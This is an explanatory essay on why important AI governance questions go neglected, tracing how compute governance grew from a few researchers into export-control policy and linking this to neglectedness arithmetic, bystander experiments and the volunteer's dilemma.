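# Why important areas of AI governance go unworked, and how people find them: the case of compute governance

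## What it means for an important problem to go unworked

AI governance is the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes laws, treaties, technical standards, AI companies' internal policies, and the work of the academics and officials who advise on them. The field is young. Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote around 2020 that AI governance was new and relatively neglected, and that he expected it to become one of the most important issues in the world. He was writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford.

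In a young field, some questions attract many researchers while equally important ones attract almost none. A gap is an important question or task that almost nobody works on. Compute governance means using control over computing hardware, or information about it, to pursue the aims of AI policy. It was a gap until about 2022. Lennart Heim was one of the few people who studied it then, and governments now write laws and conduct diplomacy over it.

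### Why chips can serve as a point of control

Developers build AI models from three technical ingredients: data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI systems, and the hardware that supplies it. AI chips are processors specialised for this work, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American firm Nvidia designs for data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Better chips explain only part of this growth, since the computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers got the rest by buying more chips.

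A government that can monitor this hardware or influence who gets it can require companies to report large training runs, give universities access to chips they could not afford, or refuse an export licence. Doing similar things with data or algorithms would be much harder. Sastry and colleagues attribute the difference to four properties of compute.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A company that trains a leading model needs thousands of chips in one place, plus the power and cooling to run them. One estimate is that a single Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Buildings on that scale need permits and grid connections, and most are easy to spot in satellite images. But an inspector who finds a data centre learns little about the work inside it, because most data centres mix AI with other computing.

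Compute is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, at the crudest by unplugging it. When one customer uses computing time, nobody else can use that time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also measurable. An official can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but nobody can measure a research team's talent this way. Lawmakers have used compute to set regulatory thresholds. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, notes that the European Union's AI Act puts its strictest reporting duties for general-purpose models on those whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but the government later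 repealed the order.

Finally, very few firms make the hardware. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips (10 nanometres and below) in 2020. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. These shares date from 2020 to 2023 and may have changed since. But as long as some steps in the supply chain have only one or two suppliers, a rule that binds a handful of companies reaches most of the world's supply. The United States used this concentration in October 2022, when it banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and put strict controls on the equipment for making them.

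Compute does become a weaker lever over time. BlueDot Impact cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about an eighth of that in two years, well under the old American threshold. Some powerful systems never needed much compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 operations. They also warn that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench those already in power. So compute governance may be a bad idea in particular cases, but it is still an important subject because large decisions depend on whether governments use the lever well.

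### Neglectedness and its formula

Neglectedness is how few people and how little money go to a problem relative to its size. The term belongs to a framework that people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited money and time, use to compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the same factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives careers advice, and it wants to know how much good one more person would do by joining a field. The framework splits that quantity into a product:

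- importance: good done per percentage point of the problem solved
- tractability: percentage points solved per 1% increase in resources
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources per extra person

Multiplying the factors cancels the intermediate units and leaves the good done per extra person. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that a user can add the scores instead of multiplying. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines tractability as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Doubling might remove 10% or more of the damage from an easy problem, but perhaps 1% from a stubborn one.

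The neglectedness factor is bare arithmetic. One person who joins a field of R people enlarges it by a fraction 1/R. The real assumption sits in the tractability factor, which treats a 1% increase as buying the same progress in a tiny field as in a huge one. That holds if returns are logarithmic, a claim that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has defended. Write B for the benefit from a field, R for the resources in it, and k and c for constants:

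B = k log R + c

The value of one more unit of resources is the slope of this curve, k/R, so if the field doubles in size, the next person to join adds half as much value.

Cotton-Barratt explains logarithmic returns by picturing a field as a large collection of separate problems, which require amounts of resources that range over several orders of magnitude. People take the best and easiest opportunities first, and each further step of equal size requires a constant multiple of the resources used for the last. The law can be tested, because it implies that progress should be linear in time if resources grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States fit this prediction. They followed a roughly linear path while spending rose exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that other causes may be involved.

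The table applies the formula to fields of different sizes, on the assumption that a doubling of researchers would solve 10% of the problem.

| Researchers | Share of a doubling | Part of the problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| from 9 to 10 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| from 99 to 100 | 0.0145 | 0.15% |
| from 999 to 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.014% |

The tenth researcher to work on a problem adds about a hundred times as much as the thousandth, even if the two are equally able. The tenth can still choose among large questions that nobody has studied, while the thousandth mostly finds harder or smaller ones, or does slightly sooner what a colleague would have done anyway. Becoming the thousandth researcher would be the better choice only if the crowded problem were more than about a hundred times as important, or as tractable, as the less crowded one.

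The exact ratio is not reliable. At R = 0 the formula gives the first researcher infinite value, which is absurd, and Cotton-Barratt himself says the theory breaks down at the very start and end of a field. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total in various fields and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. Under a square-root relation, the tenth researcher adds about ten times as much as the thousandth. That may be more accurate for a field as new as AI governance, if the number of leading contributors is any guide to progress, which Cotton-Barratt doubts. Some problems also don't yield to small efforts at all, only to a large one. But where returns diminish, an extra person usually matters more in a field with fewer people.

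### Unnoticed, left alone, or out of view

All of this assumes that R is known. A search for work on a question in AI governance might turn up almost nothing for several quite different reasons.

An important problem may go unworked because nobody has noticed it. The most useful contribution is then to describe it clearly enough for others to act on. Dafoe gives the example of H. G. Wells, who imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched what they would do to relations between states. This helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, foresee that such weapons would call for global control.

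In other cases, people have noticed the problem but left it alone. Sastry and colleagues credit T. Hwang as among the first to highlight the significance of compute for AI governance, in 2018. They add that he did not explore it in as much detail as their own paper, which had nineteen authors and came out six years later. An outsider who finds an early mention like this can infer that somebody has looked at the idea. If little followed, the reason could be a flaw in the idea, or it could equally be that every reader was busy with something else.

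The remaining possibility is that people are working on the problem where the searcher cannot see them. The American export controls of October 2022 set detailed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and officials presumably spent months preparing them. A researcher who surveyed the published literature that summer would have missed their work. Work inside companies can be just as hard to see. According to Sastry and colleagues, only the AI companies knew the specifics of their most advanced training runs before the executive order of 2023.

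When a problem looks neglected only because the work on it is hidden, outsiders overestimate what one more person would add. If an outsider can see ten people working on a problem and another ninety work on it inside ministries and companies, the outsider will take R to be 10 when it is 100. Under logarithmic returns, their estimate of what one more person would add will be ten times too high.

### Counting the people

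Most attempts to measure neglect start with headcounts. The latest broad count of the field, from 2025, estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, the research that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and about 500 in AI governance and policy. These figures are reported second-hand in *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page from EA Crux Project. The count's compiler looked for organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The governance list has 45 organisations, and its largest entry, with 50 people, is the European AI Office, to which developers report under the AI Act.

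Estimates of this kind can be too low or too high. The list has ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about eighteen. It has 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work there was specifically about governing the most powerful AI. Readers had already argued about the same centre in the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). One commenter found 21 research fellows, noted that many of them worked at other organisations, and suggested counting five.

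The larger omission is people who work on AI safety without calling it that. The count covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out many university researchers and much of the staff of AI companies. EA Crux Project notes that 80,000 Hours gets "several thousand people" by including researchers at the major laboratories and in academia.

A Bloomberg column from March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gives a rough figure for the companies, estimating that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat, an anonymous commentary on the column, gives the tally as 373 and objects that it leaves "safety" undefined, although alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), policy work and the moderation of harmful content are different jobs. The objection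 is a strong one, because Mentat mentions roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI, whereas the 2025 count lists 25, including both technical and governance staff. OpenAI's safety staff is very unlikely to have grown eightfold between those dates, so most of the difference probably comes from how "safety" is defined.

Older counts are useful mainly for showing the trend. In 2022 the same compiler estimated 300 people in technical safety and 100 in governance and other non-technical work. On these figures, governance grew fivefold in three years, or about 70% a year. EA Crux Project puts its growth at 30% a year, so part of the apparent growth must come from a longer list of organisations, though few would doubt that the field grew a great deal.

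Funding is a second measure. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at 110 to 130 million dollars in 2024. Dividing that total by the 1,100 people in the headcount would give a poor estimate of funding per person, because governments and companies pay many of those people from budgets it doesn't include. The total also doesn't show which questions the money went to.

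Publications are the easiest thing to search for, but a search misses internal memos and classified assessments. Searching by label also misses people. In 2022 a search of Google Scholar found 45 researchers whose profiles carried the tag "AI governance", and by 2025 there were more than 300. A trade lawyer who specialises in semiconductor export rules may know more about compute governance than most of them and would have no reason to use the tag. Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of research in AI governance lies outside the written product, in the expertise, credibility and network of people that the research builds up. If he is right, counting papers could understate how well prepared a field is, or overstate it if the field has nobody whom a minister would consult.

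The main problem with these totals, for someone choosing a question to work on, is that they combine people working on different topics. If governance did grow from 100 people to 500, logarithmic returns imply that the next recruit adds a fifth as much as a recruit did in 2022, assuming the problem stayed the same size. But that is an average over the whole field, and the 2025 count does not divide governance staff by topic, so the 500 could include a hundred people who work on compute or only five.

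## How compute governance went from few researchers to national policy

Publication dates give a rough idea of how many people worked on compute in a given year. By the middle of 2021, the main public sources were one long paper, a blog post with a striking graph, some reports from a Washington think tank, and four entries in a list of research ideas. Sixteen months later, the United States restricted AI chip exports to China. By 2025, a Washington conference on technical AI policy drew about 200 to 300 people.

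### The public record up to mid-2021

In March 2018, Tim Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, published a long paper, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018). He complained that most accounts of AI's effects on society left out the hardware. For example, a 2016 White House report listed more powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress, along with big data and better algorithms, but didn't discuss them further. He found the same pattern in reports from the European Union and civil society groups. On that view, computers matter only because they get faster, which leaves policymakers little to decide about them.

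Hwang argued that the type of chip and where companies make it also matter. A specialised chip outperforms a general-purpose one but handles fewer tasks. Training a model also makes different demands on hardware from inference, which means running the trained model. Energy use may hardly matter in the data centre that trains an image-recognition system, but it matters a great deal in the phone that runs it. Training and inference can therefore happen on different hardware, in different places and under different owners. The longest part of the paper covers the supply chain. Hwang pointed out that because governments regard semiconductors as a matter of national security, their trade and industrial policies directly affect the hardware that AI runs on. He closed with some remarks on hardware as a policy tool. The central idea of compute governance had therefore been published four and a half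 years before the export controls.

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the graph in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a blog post better known as "AI and Compute". AI Impacts quoted its main result on 17 May 2018 in *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Since 2012, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months (3.4 in OpenAI's later version) and grown more than 300,000-fold. Under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, it would have grown about twelvefold.

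Companies rarely published how much compute they used, so Amodei and Hernandez had to estimate it. AlexNet, the image-recognition system with which their series starts, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips. Each chip could perform at most 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second, and they assumed that training achieved a third of that. Over five and a half days this comes to

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 475,200 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations.

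They also worked out the number of additions and multiplications from AlexNet's design and got 4.7 × 10^17. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend that spans five orders of magnitude.

Amodei and Hernandez remarked that compute is unusually easy to quantify compared with data and algorithms, one of the properties that now make it attractive to regulators. They wanted to use it to measure progress and did not suggest that anyone control the chips. They advised policymakers to prepare for safety problems and malicious use, and OpenAI later added that governments should consider more funding for academic research, since some of it was becoming expensive.

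That suggestion came from people who worked on national security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a primer on AI chips by Saif Khan in 2020 and further reports on the semiconductor supply chain in 2021. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) summarises their argument. The reports argue that China cannot make the most advanced chips and has to import them, and that the United States and its allies should preserve this dependence by controlling the sale of chipmaking equipment, materials and software. They recommend that these countries then use the dependence to monitor where advanced chips go, and consider denying them to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and firms that work with the Chinese military.

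Markus Anderljung, who wrote the entries on compute in that list, thought that researchers had explored this question in far more detail than any other in compute governance. He also had doubts about the third step. He thought China's dependence was valuable mostly because it kept the two countries reliant on each other and let the United States track how China used the chips. If the United States refused too many sales, China would spend heavily on its own chip industry, and both advantages would disappear. He guessed that American policymakers would find it very hard not to overuse the tool, though he noted that the United States had let the Soviet Union buy some supercomputers during the Cold War.

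The list had eighteen ideas, collected from people around the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and four of them concerned compute. One was about compute funds, through which a government gives academics or safety researchers access to chips. Anderljung asked why a government should give out computing time instead of money. Buying in bulk is cheaper, and universities may undervalue compute or make it administratively hard to buy. On the other hand, academics need citations, and they may get more of them by spending a grant on another postdoc.

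Another idea was to make cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, responsible for some of what their customers do. Anderljung and Carlier credit Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge, with a scheme in which the rules tighten as a customer's compute grows. Large users would have to report what they were doing, false reports would be illegal, and a regulator would make spot checks. Two years later a US executive order also required large training runs to be reported, though nothing here suggests that its drafters knew of Avin's scheme. Avin had not published it, and Miles Brundage's work on why compute is governable, which the list also cites, was still forthcoming. Anderljung suggested that people seeking further advice contact him, Brundage, Avin or Khan, and a newcomer in June 2021 could find little more than that.

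### Heim's way in

Lennart Heim trained as an electrical engineer, specialised in computer engineering, and researched how to run machine learning on small devices. He described his change of field in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). AI had seemed important to him, but technical safety research looked very hard, and a hardware engineer seemed able to contribute only better AI chips. He recalled thinking, "That seems bad," presumably because better chips would speed up the technology he was worried about, and he dropped the subject.

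He returned to it when he noticed how much AI systems depended on compute. He searched the web for "AI and compute" and found little. Then he saw OpenAI's graph, which showed an exponential rise, and thought somebody ought to be looking into it. He found nobody who was, and at first took this as a sign that he must be wrong. But he asked people why no one worked on it, and they responded by asking if he wanted to.

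Heim told this story two years after the event, and "nobody" is a little too strong. He said in the interview that he would have expected somebody to at least list compute as an open question, but he found nothing. Anderljung and Carlier had listed it in June 2021. Perhaps he searched before then, or missed a document that circulated in a small community. By the time he published his own work, he knew their list and drew on it. At the start, he mainly lacked a colleague who focused on compute and could tell him what remained to be done.

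Heim's first contribution was *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a series of four posts he wrote in a research programme at Stanford University. One of his two mentors, Ashwin Acharya, worked at CSET. Heim spent only about 300 hours on the series, roughly two months of full-time work, and described it as a test of his interest in the topic and his fit for it. He told readers that he was more confident about hardware engineering than about what the trends meant for AI as a whole.

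The series first explains what compute does in an AI system, then how to forecast compute. Heim splits the growth of usable compute into three parts: cheaper hardware, higher spending, and algorithms that get more out of each operation. The distinction matters because the parts have different limits. Spending, for instance, can jump in a single year, but it can't keep growing at a rate that would soon exceed what any company can pay. The third post introduces compute governance as a branch of AI governance, and the fourth lists questions for others to work on.

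Heim also revised OpenAI's figure. The summary of *Transformative AI and Compute* quotes the 3.4-month doubling time alongside an updated estimate of 6.2 months for the period from 2012 to mid-2021. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months produces about 200,000-fold growth, compared with about 800-fold for doubling every 6.2 months. The slower rate is still much faster than Moore's law, but a forecaster who extended OpenAI's trend would have expected costs to reach their ceiling far sooner.

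Heim added less that was new on governance, and he credited Anderljung and Carlier with identifying the features that make compute governable. His own observation was that the people he had talked to largely agreed on the goal of compute governance, which was to restrict access for less cautious developers, though not on the policies. In most of AI governance, he wrote, people disagreed even about which intermediate goals to pursue. In a footnote, he wrote that he thought it somewhat likely that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly within the next decades, and might even classify it as a weapon. Harsher export restrictions came about a year later.

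The series is most useful to a newcomer for its account of what was missing. Few papers covered trends in compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and most of those covered a single aspect. Heim suspected that the cause was a shortage of data. Developers seldom published how much compute a model had used and didn't publish what they had spent, so anyone who wanted to study the trend first had to build a dataset. Heim released his own and asked others to do the same. He also wanted more hardware experts, more engineers able to run very large models at organisations that cared about safety, and more work with economists, because prices and budgets drive much of the trend. None of these gaps required a new theory, and a trained engineer with a spreadsheet could start collecting the data and studying the trends.

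### Controls first, then a field

The small research community can't take much credit for the American export controls of October 2022. CSET had made the public case, and officials had presumably done their own groundwork. But the controls changed the researchers' task from persuading others that compute mattered to assessing and improving a large policy.

The controls covered Chinese buyers in general, while the measures that Anderljung and Carlier had attributed to CSET targeted particular buyers, such as military suppliers. Whether this was the overuse that Anderljung had feared depends on the aim of the controls. A rule about named buyers may still let a lot of chips reach the Chinese military, since many in Washington believe that civilian firms in China share their technology with it. But a general ban gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which works against the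 aim of keeping it dependent and observable.

Heim and colleagues say the controls are meant to hamper China's ability to develop the most advanced models, which developers train on tens of thousands of chips at once. They suggest a narrower way to do this, in which manufacturers could sell China chips that exchange data at high speed with only a small number of other chips. These chips would be adequate for a hospital or a small company but hard to combine into a giant training cluster. Nobody made such chips when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

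The 2021 list also mentioned a gap in existing export controls. The United States already restricted exports of certain advanced chips under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on exports of arms and goods with military uses. Those restrictions did not cover cloud computing, so a foreign customer could rent time on a chip that it was not allowed to import. Anderljung thought countries might close the gap by reinterpreting the existing rules, but he worried that export controls would lead people to see compute governance as a national security issue and make global cooperation harder later.

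By June 2023, when he gave the interview, Heim was a research fellow at GovAI and was working out how a monitoring system might operate. He proposed starting with the largest users. Fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. Most of them rented their chips from a cloud company or had one as a partner, so a regulator could keep a register of everyone who owned more than 5,000 chips and ask those owners who their biggest customers were, rather than approach each user.

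One obstacle is that cloud companies have built their business on not knowing what customers do. As Heim pointed out, Netflix can run on Amazon's servers, although the two compete in video streaming, because Amazon doesn't see inside its work. Cloud companies do know how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours, since they bill for that. Heim thought this information would already be a great help. The cloud also gives regulators an advantage because the provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a chip that has left the country is much harder to control.

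Yonadav Shavit addressed the harder case in which the owner of the chips is dishonest. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, describes how an inspector could check that a developer had followed rules on large training runs. Software on each chip would occasionally save a record of the model held in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show an inspector how it had produced the recorded models. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. The scheme needs all three parts. For example, a developer with untracked chips could train a forbidden model on them and show the inspector perfect records for the rest.

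The proposal also relies on chips that their owners can't tamper with. Heim told Wiblin that policymakers love hardware solutions and tend to assume they will work. He told them that computer security is terrible. Apple took years to make the iPhone as secure as it is, he said, and someone willing to pay $100 million could probably still break into one. A government that wanted to hide a training run might well pay that much, so he preferred mechanisms that engineers had already tested elsewhere, and data centres where customers never touch the machines.

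The 19-author report by Sastry and colleagues, published in February 2024, gathered this work in one place. Its author list shows how the field had grown, and from where. It includes five people at OpenAI, four at GovAI and four at Cambridge, along with a lawyer at the University of Toronto and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Anderljung, Brundage and Avin, three of the four names a newcomer could have found in 2021, are also on it. The OpenAI connection is a reason for some caution. Heim and colleagues themselves called it healthy to suspect a paper with co-authors at an AI developer of favouring developers' interests. They added that many of the mechanisms had received only cursory study.

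The report groups the uses of compute under three headings. Visibility means finding out who develops and runs large AI systems. Much of this can be done without access to private data, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. Allocation means steering chips towards some projects and away from others. A group of governments could hold a large reserve of compute and release more or less of it to adjust the pace of AI progress. Enforcement means using hardware to make people follow the rules. The most speculative enforcement proposal is a shared start switch, similar to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which would let a very risky training run begin only if several parties approved it with their own cryptographic keys. Sastry and colleagues say in their abstract that governments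 or companies were already piloting some of these ideas, while others still needed fundamental research.

On 31 May 2025, Heim opened the second day of a meeting in Washington on technical AI policy. He said the subject had been something of a niche when he began four or five years earlier, and he now estimated the audience at "200, 300" (Heim, 2025, *Day 2 Opening Remarks*). Engineers had brought graphics chips to demonstrate mechanisms that had existed mostly on paper in 2021.

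That figure was a speaker's guess from the stage. The meeting also covered more than chips, and Heim's examples included the energy supply for data centres and tests of what AI models can do. Some of the audience may have come out of curiosity, and some people who worked on compute will have missed it, so the figure is not an exact count of people in compute governance. Even so, after any plausible correction, the 2025 figure would still be larger than the handful of contacts Anderljung suggested in 2021.

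### The rules and the people who enforce them

American chip policy has since become more selective. Under a January 2026 rule, the US government decides case by case whether to license sales of certain AI chips to China. This is closer to what CSET and Anderljung had in mind in 2021, since officials can distinguish one buyer from another. It also takes more work than applying a ban, which requires officials to know whether a chip is on the list. To judge an individual sale, they must find out who the buyer is, what the buyer could do with that number of chips, and whether the chips are likely to stay where the seller sends them.

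The work falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences and investigates breaches. Its capacity depends on expertise as well as budget. Heim gave Wiblin the example of looking at some chips' specifications and deciding where to set the threshold if the goal is to dampen a race between countries. This requires knowing how a chip's speed and connections affect training, what the manufacturer will redesign in response, and how the other government will react. Heim said in 2023 that governments, think tanks and AI companies' governance teams all lacked people with the technical part of that knowledge. He thought many engineers who went to work in Congress on fellowships left because companies such as Google offered an easier life.

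Once a chip has left the country, an agency has few ways to find out where it is. In 2023 Wiblin and Harris described AI chips as readily available and untracked. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for export-controlled chips. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, making the chip seem further away than it is, but can't speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine, which is the kind of tampering Heim worried about.

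Location checks of this kind were still a proposal when Heim spoke in Washington that month, and he described hardware mechanisms as "just getting started". A working check could reveal that a chip sold to a firm in one country is now in another, but not who is renting it or what they are training on it.

### What is well covered and what is not

The shortage of data has narrowed more than any other gap Heim listed in 2021. Epoch AI now tracks training compute and tests of models' abilities, and it has worked with Heim and colleagues to publish a database of more than 700 supercomputers. Another person plotting the growth of compute will probably add little. The general case for compute as a point of control is also well covered, since a newcomer can read it in a single report.

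Competition between the United States and China over chips was the best-studied question in 2021, and it has drawn more effort since. Heim moved to RAND, a large American research organisation that advises the government on security, where much of his work compares how many AI chips each country makes and how good they are. His GovAI profile also lists him as a professor at RAND's graduate school. A newcomer might still find a good question in this area, such as how well case-by-case licensing works in practice, but many people are already working on it.

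Fewer people work on the engineering. In his 2025 remarks, Heim said he most wanted to see more work on verification, including checks on what AI companies do at home, where outsiders mostly rely on the companies' own accounts. Chips that can connect to only a limited number of others, and switches that need several keys, require people who can design hardware and test whether an attacker can defeat it. Few policy researchers can do either. Heim has an interest in attracting recruits, but his opinion is consistent with the 2024 report, which described these ideas as under-researched. Building and testing a mechanism also takes longer than writing a paper about one.

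Progress on the questions about cloud companies has been slower than their importance would suggest. Anderljung asked in 2021 how a government could tell whether a provider was following the rules, and whether customers would move to a laxer one. He gave the recent example of Parler, a social network that was back online with another provider within about a month of being dropped by Amazon's cloud business after the attack on the US Capitol. Two years later Heim still called it an open question whether governments could stop someone from assembling a dangerous amount of compute.

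There is also a shortage of people who can explain technical news to officials as it breaks. Heim gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had recently presented a strong model and reported using only about 2,000 chips. Many commentators compared this with the 100,000 they remembered hearing about from OpenAI, and concluded that compute no longer mattered and that the export controls had failed. Heim thought both conclusions were wrong and the model was fairly predictable, though he admitted that he isn't neutral, since he works on compute. To check his view, an official would need to know what the 2,000 chips had done, what the 100,000 were for, and how quickly training was getting cheaper anyway. Heim told his audience that there were "not that many adults in the room" who could work this out.

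## The assumption that someone else is already doing it

People who notice an important problem often assume someone else is already working on it. If everyone who notices assumes this, nobody works on it, even though any of them might have if they had been the only one to notice. Psychologists call one part of this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. They have mostly studied it in staged emergencies, which are very different from a neglected question about AI chips.

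### The bystander experiments

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in a New York street. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments for more than half an hour and that none of them had called the police. Researchers have since questioned that account, but at the time commentators took it as proof of moral decay or the alienation of city life. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected instead that people had failed to act because there were so many witnesses. Each witness could see lights and figures in other windows but could not tell what those people were doing.

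Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, gave several reasons why a witness in that position might hold back. Each witness shares the responsibility, and any later blame, with all the others. Someone else may also have called for help already, in which case another call would be pointless or even get in the way.

To test the idea, Darley and Latané recruited 72 students at New York University and put each one alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. The students expected to discuss the problems of college life with others over an intercom, but every other voice was a recording. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die and, after about two minutes, went silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask the others what they were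 doing. Some students believed that nobody else could hear the seizure, while others believed that one or four other people could. Darley and Latané timed how long each student took to leave the room and get help.

| Other bystanders | Students | Responded before the victim went silent | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| one | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

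Every student who believed they were the only one listening eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who believed four others were also listening did.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and when the experimenter came in they asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still deciding whether to help. Personality tests, including measures of alienation and social responsibility, did not predict who would help. The students also said that the presence of other people had not affected what they did, but the table shows that it had. People who never took up a research problem might be just as wrong about why they didn't.

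A victim cares less about how each bystander behaves than about whether anyone comes. If each of n bystanders helps with probability P, independently of the others, the probability that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − P)^n.

With the percentages in the table, this gives 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five. Each person's reluctance almost exactly cancels the advantage of having more people, but the victim waits longer for help. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a single bystander would have helped in about half of cases and a group of five in none.

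Groups can respond worse to a problem when their members can see each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and errors of reasoning, describes another experiment by the same researchers in *Bystander Apathy*. Smoke came into a room from under a door, and 75% of people who were alone reported it. When three people sat there together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. If the three had acted independently at the 75% rate, someone would have reported it 98% of the time. Part of the explanation is that everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees calm faces and mistakenly concludes that nothing is wrong. This differs from the intercom experiment, where the students knew there was a problem.

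Later studies mostly confirm that individuals hold back when others are present. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations and when the bystanders were not strangers. In an earlier experiment by Fischer and three co-authors, described in The Psychologist, participants could go to help a woman when a man turned violent. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with someone else did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and feel more pressure to act.

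Laboratory studies use small groups, and the other members are often actors told to do nothing. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues instead analysed surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about sixteen bystanders were present and about four intervened. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

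The researchers defined help broadly, counting even a calming gesture, but they missed anyone who only shouted because the footage had no sound. The cameras covered city centres with many bars, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Somebody usually helped even though most bystanders did nothing, but the study does not show whether each person would have been more likely to help if alone, so it does not refute Darley and Latané.

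### The volunteer's dilemma

Rational calculation alone can lead people to hold back, as in the game described in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985). Each of n people decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. If at least one volunteers, everyone gets a benefit b; otherwise, nobody gets anything. Each volunteer loses an amount c, which is smaller than b.

In Diekmann's game, a selfish player's best choice depends on what the others do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where refusing to cooperate is always best. A player who knows that nobody else will volunteer should do so, because b is larger than c, but should do nothing if someone else will volunteer. If the members of the group agree in advance on who will volunteer, the group does well and nobody has a reason to break the agreement.

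Without an agreement, and with nothing to distinguish one person from another, the natural solution is for everyone to volunteer with the same probability p. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. A person who waits gets b unless all n − 1 others wait too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1). People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them:

b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)]

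Solving for p gives the probability that each person volunteers:

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

The probability that nobody does is (1 − p)^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

Suppose that the cost is a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.2.

| People | Each volunteers | Nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 30 | 5% | 19% |

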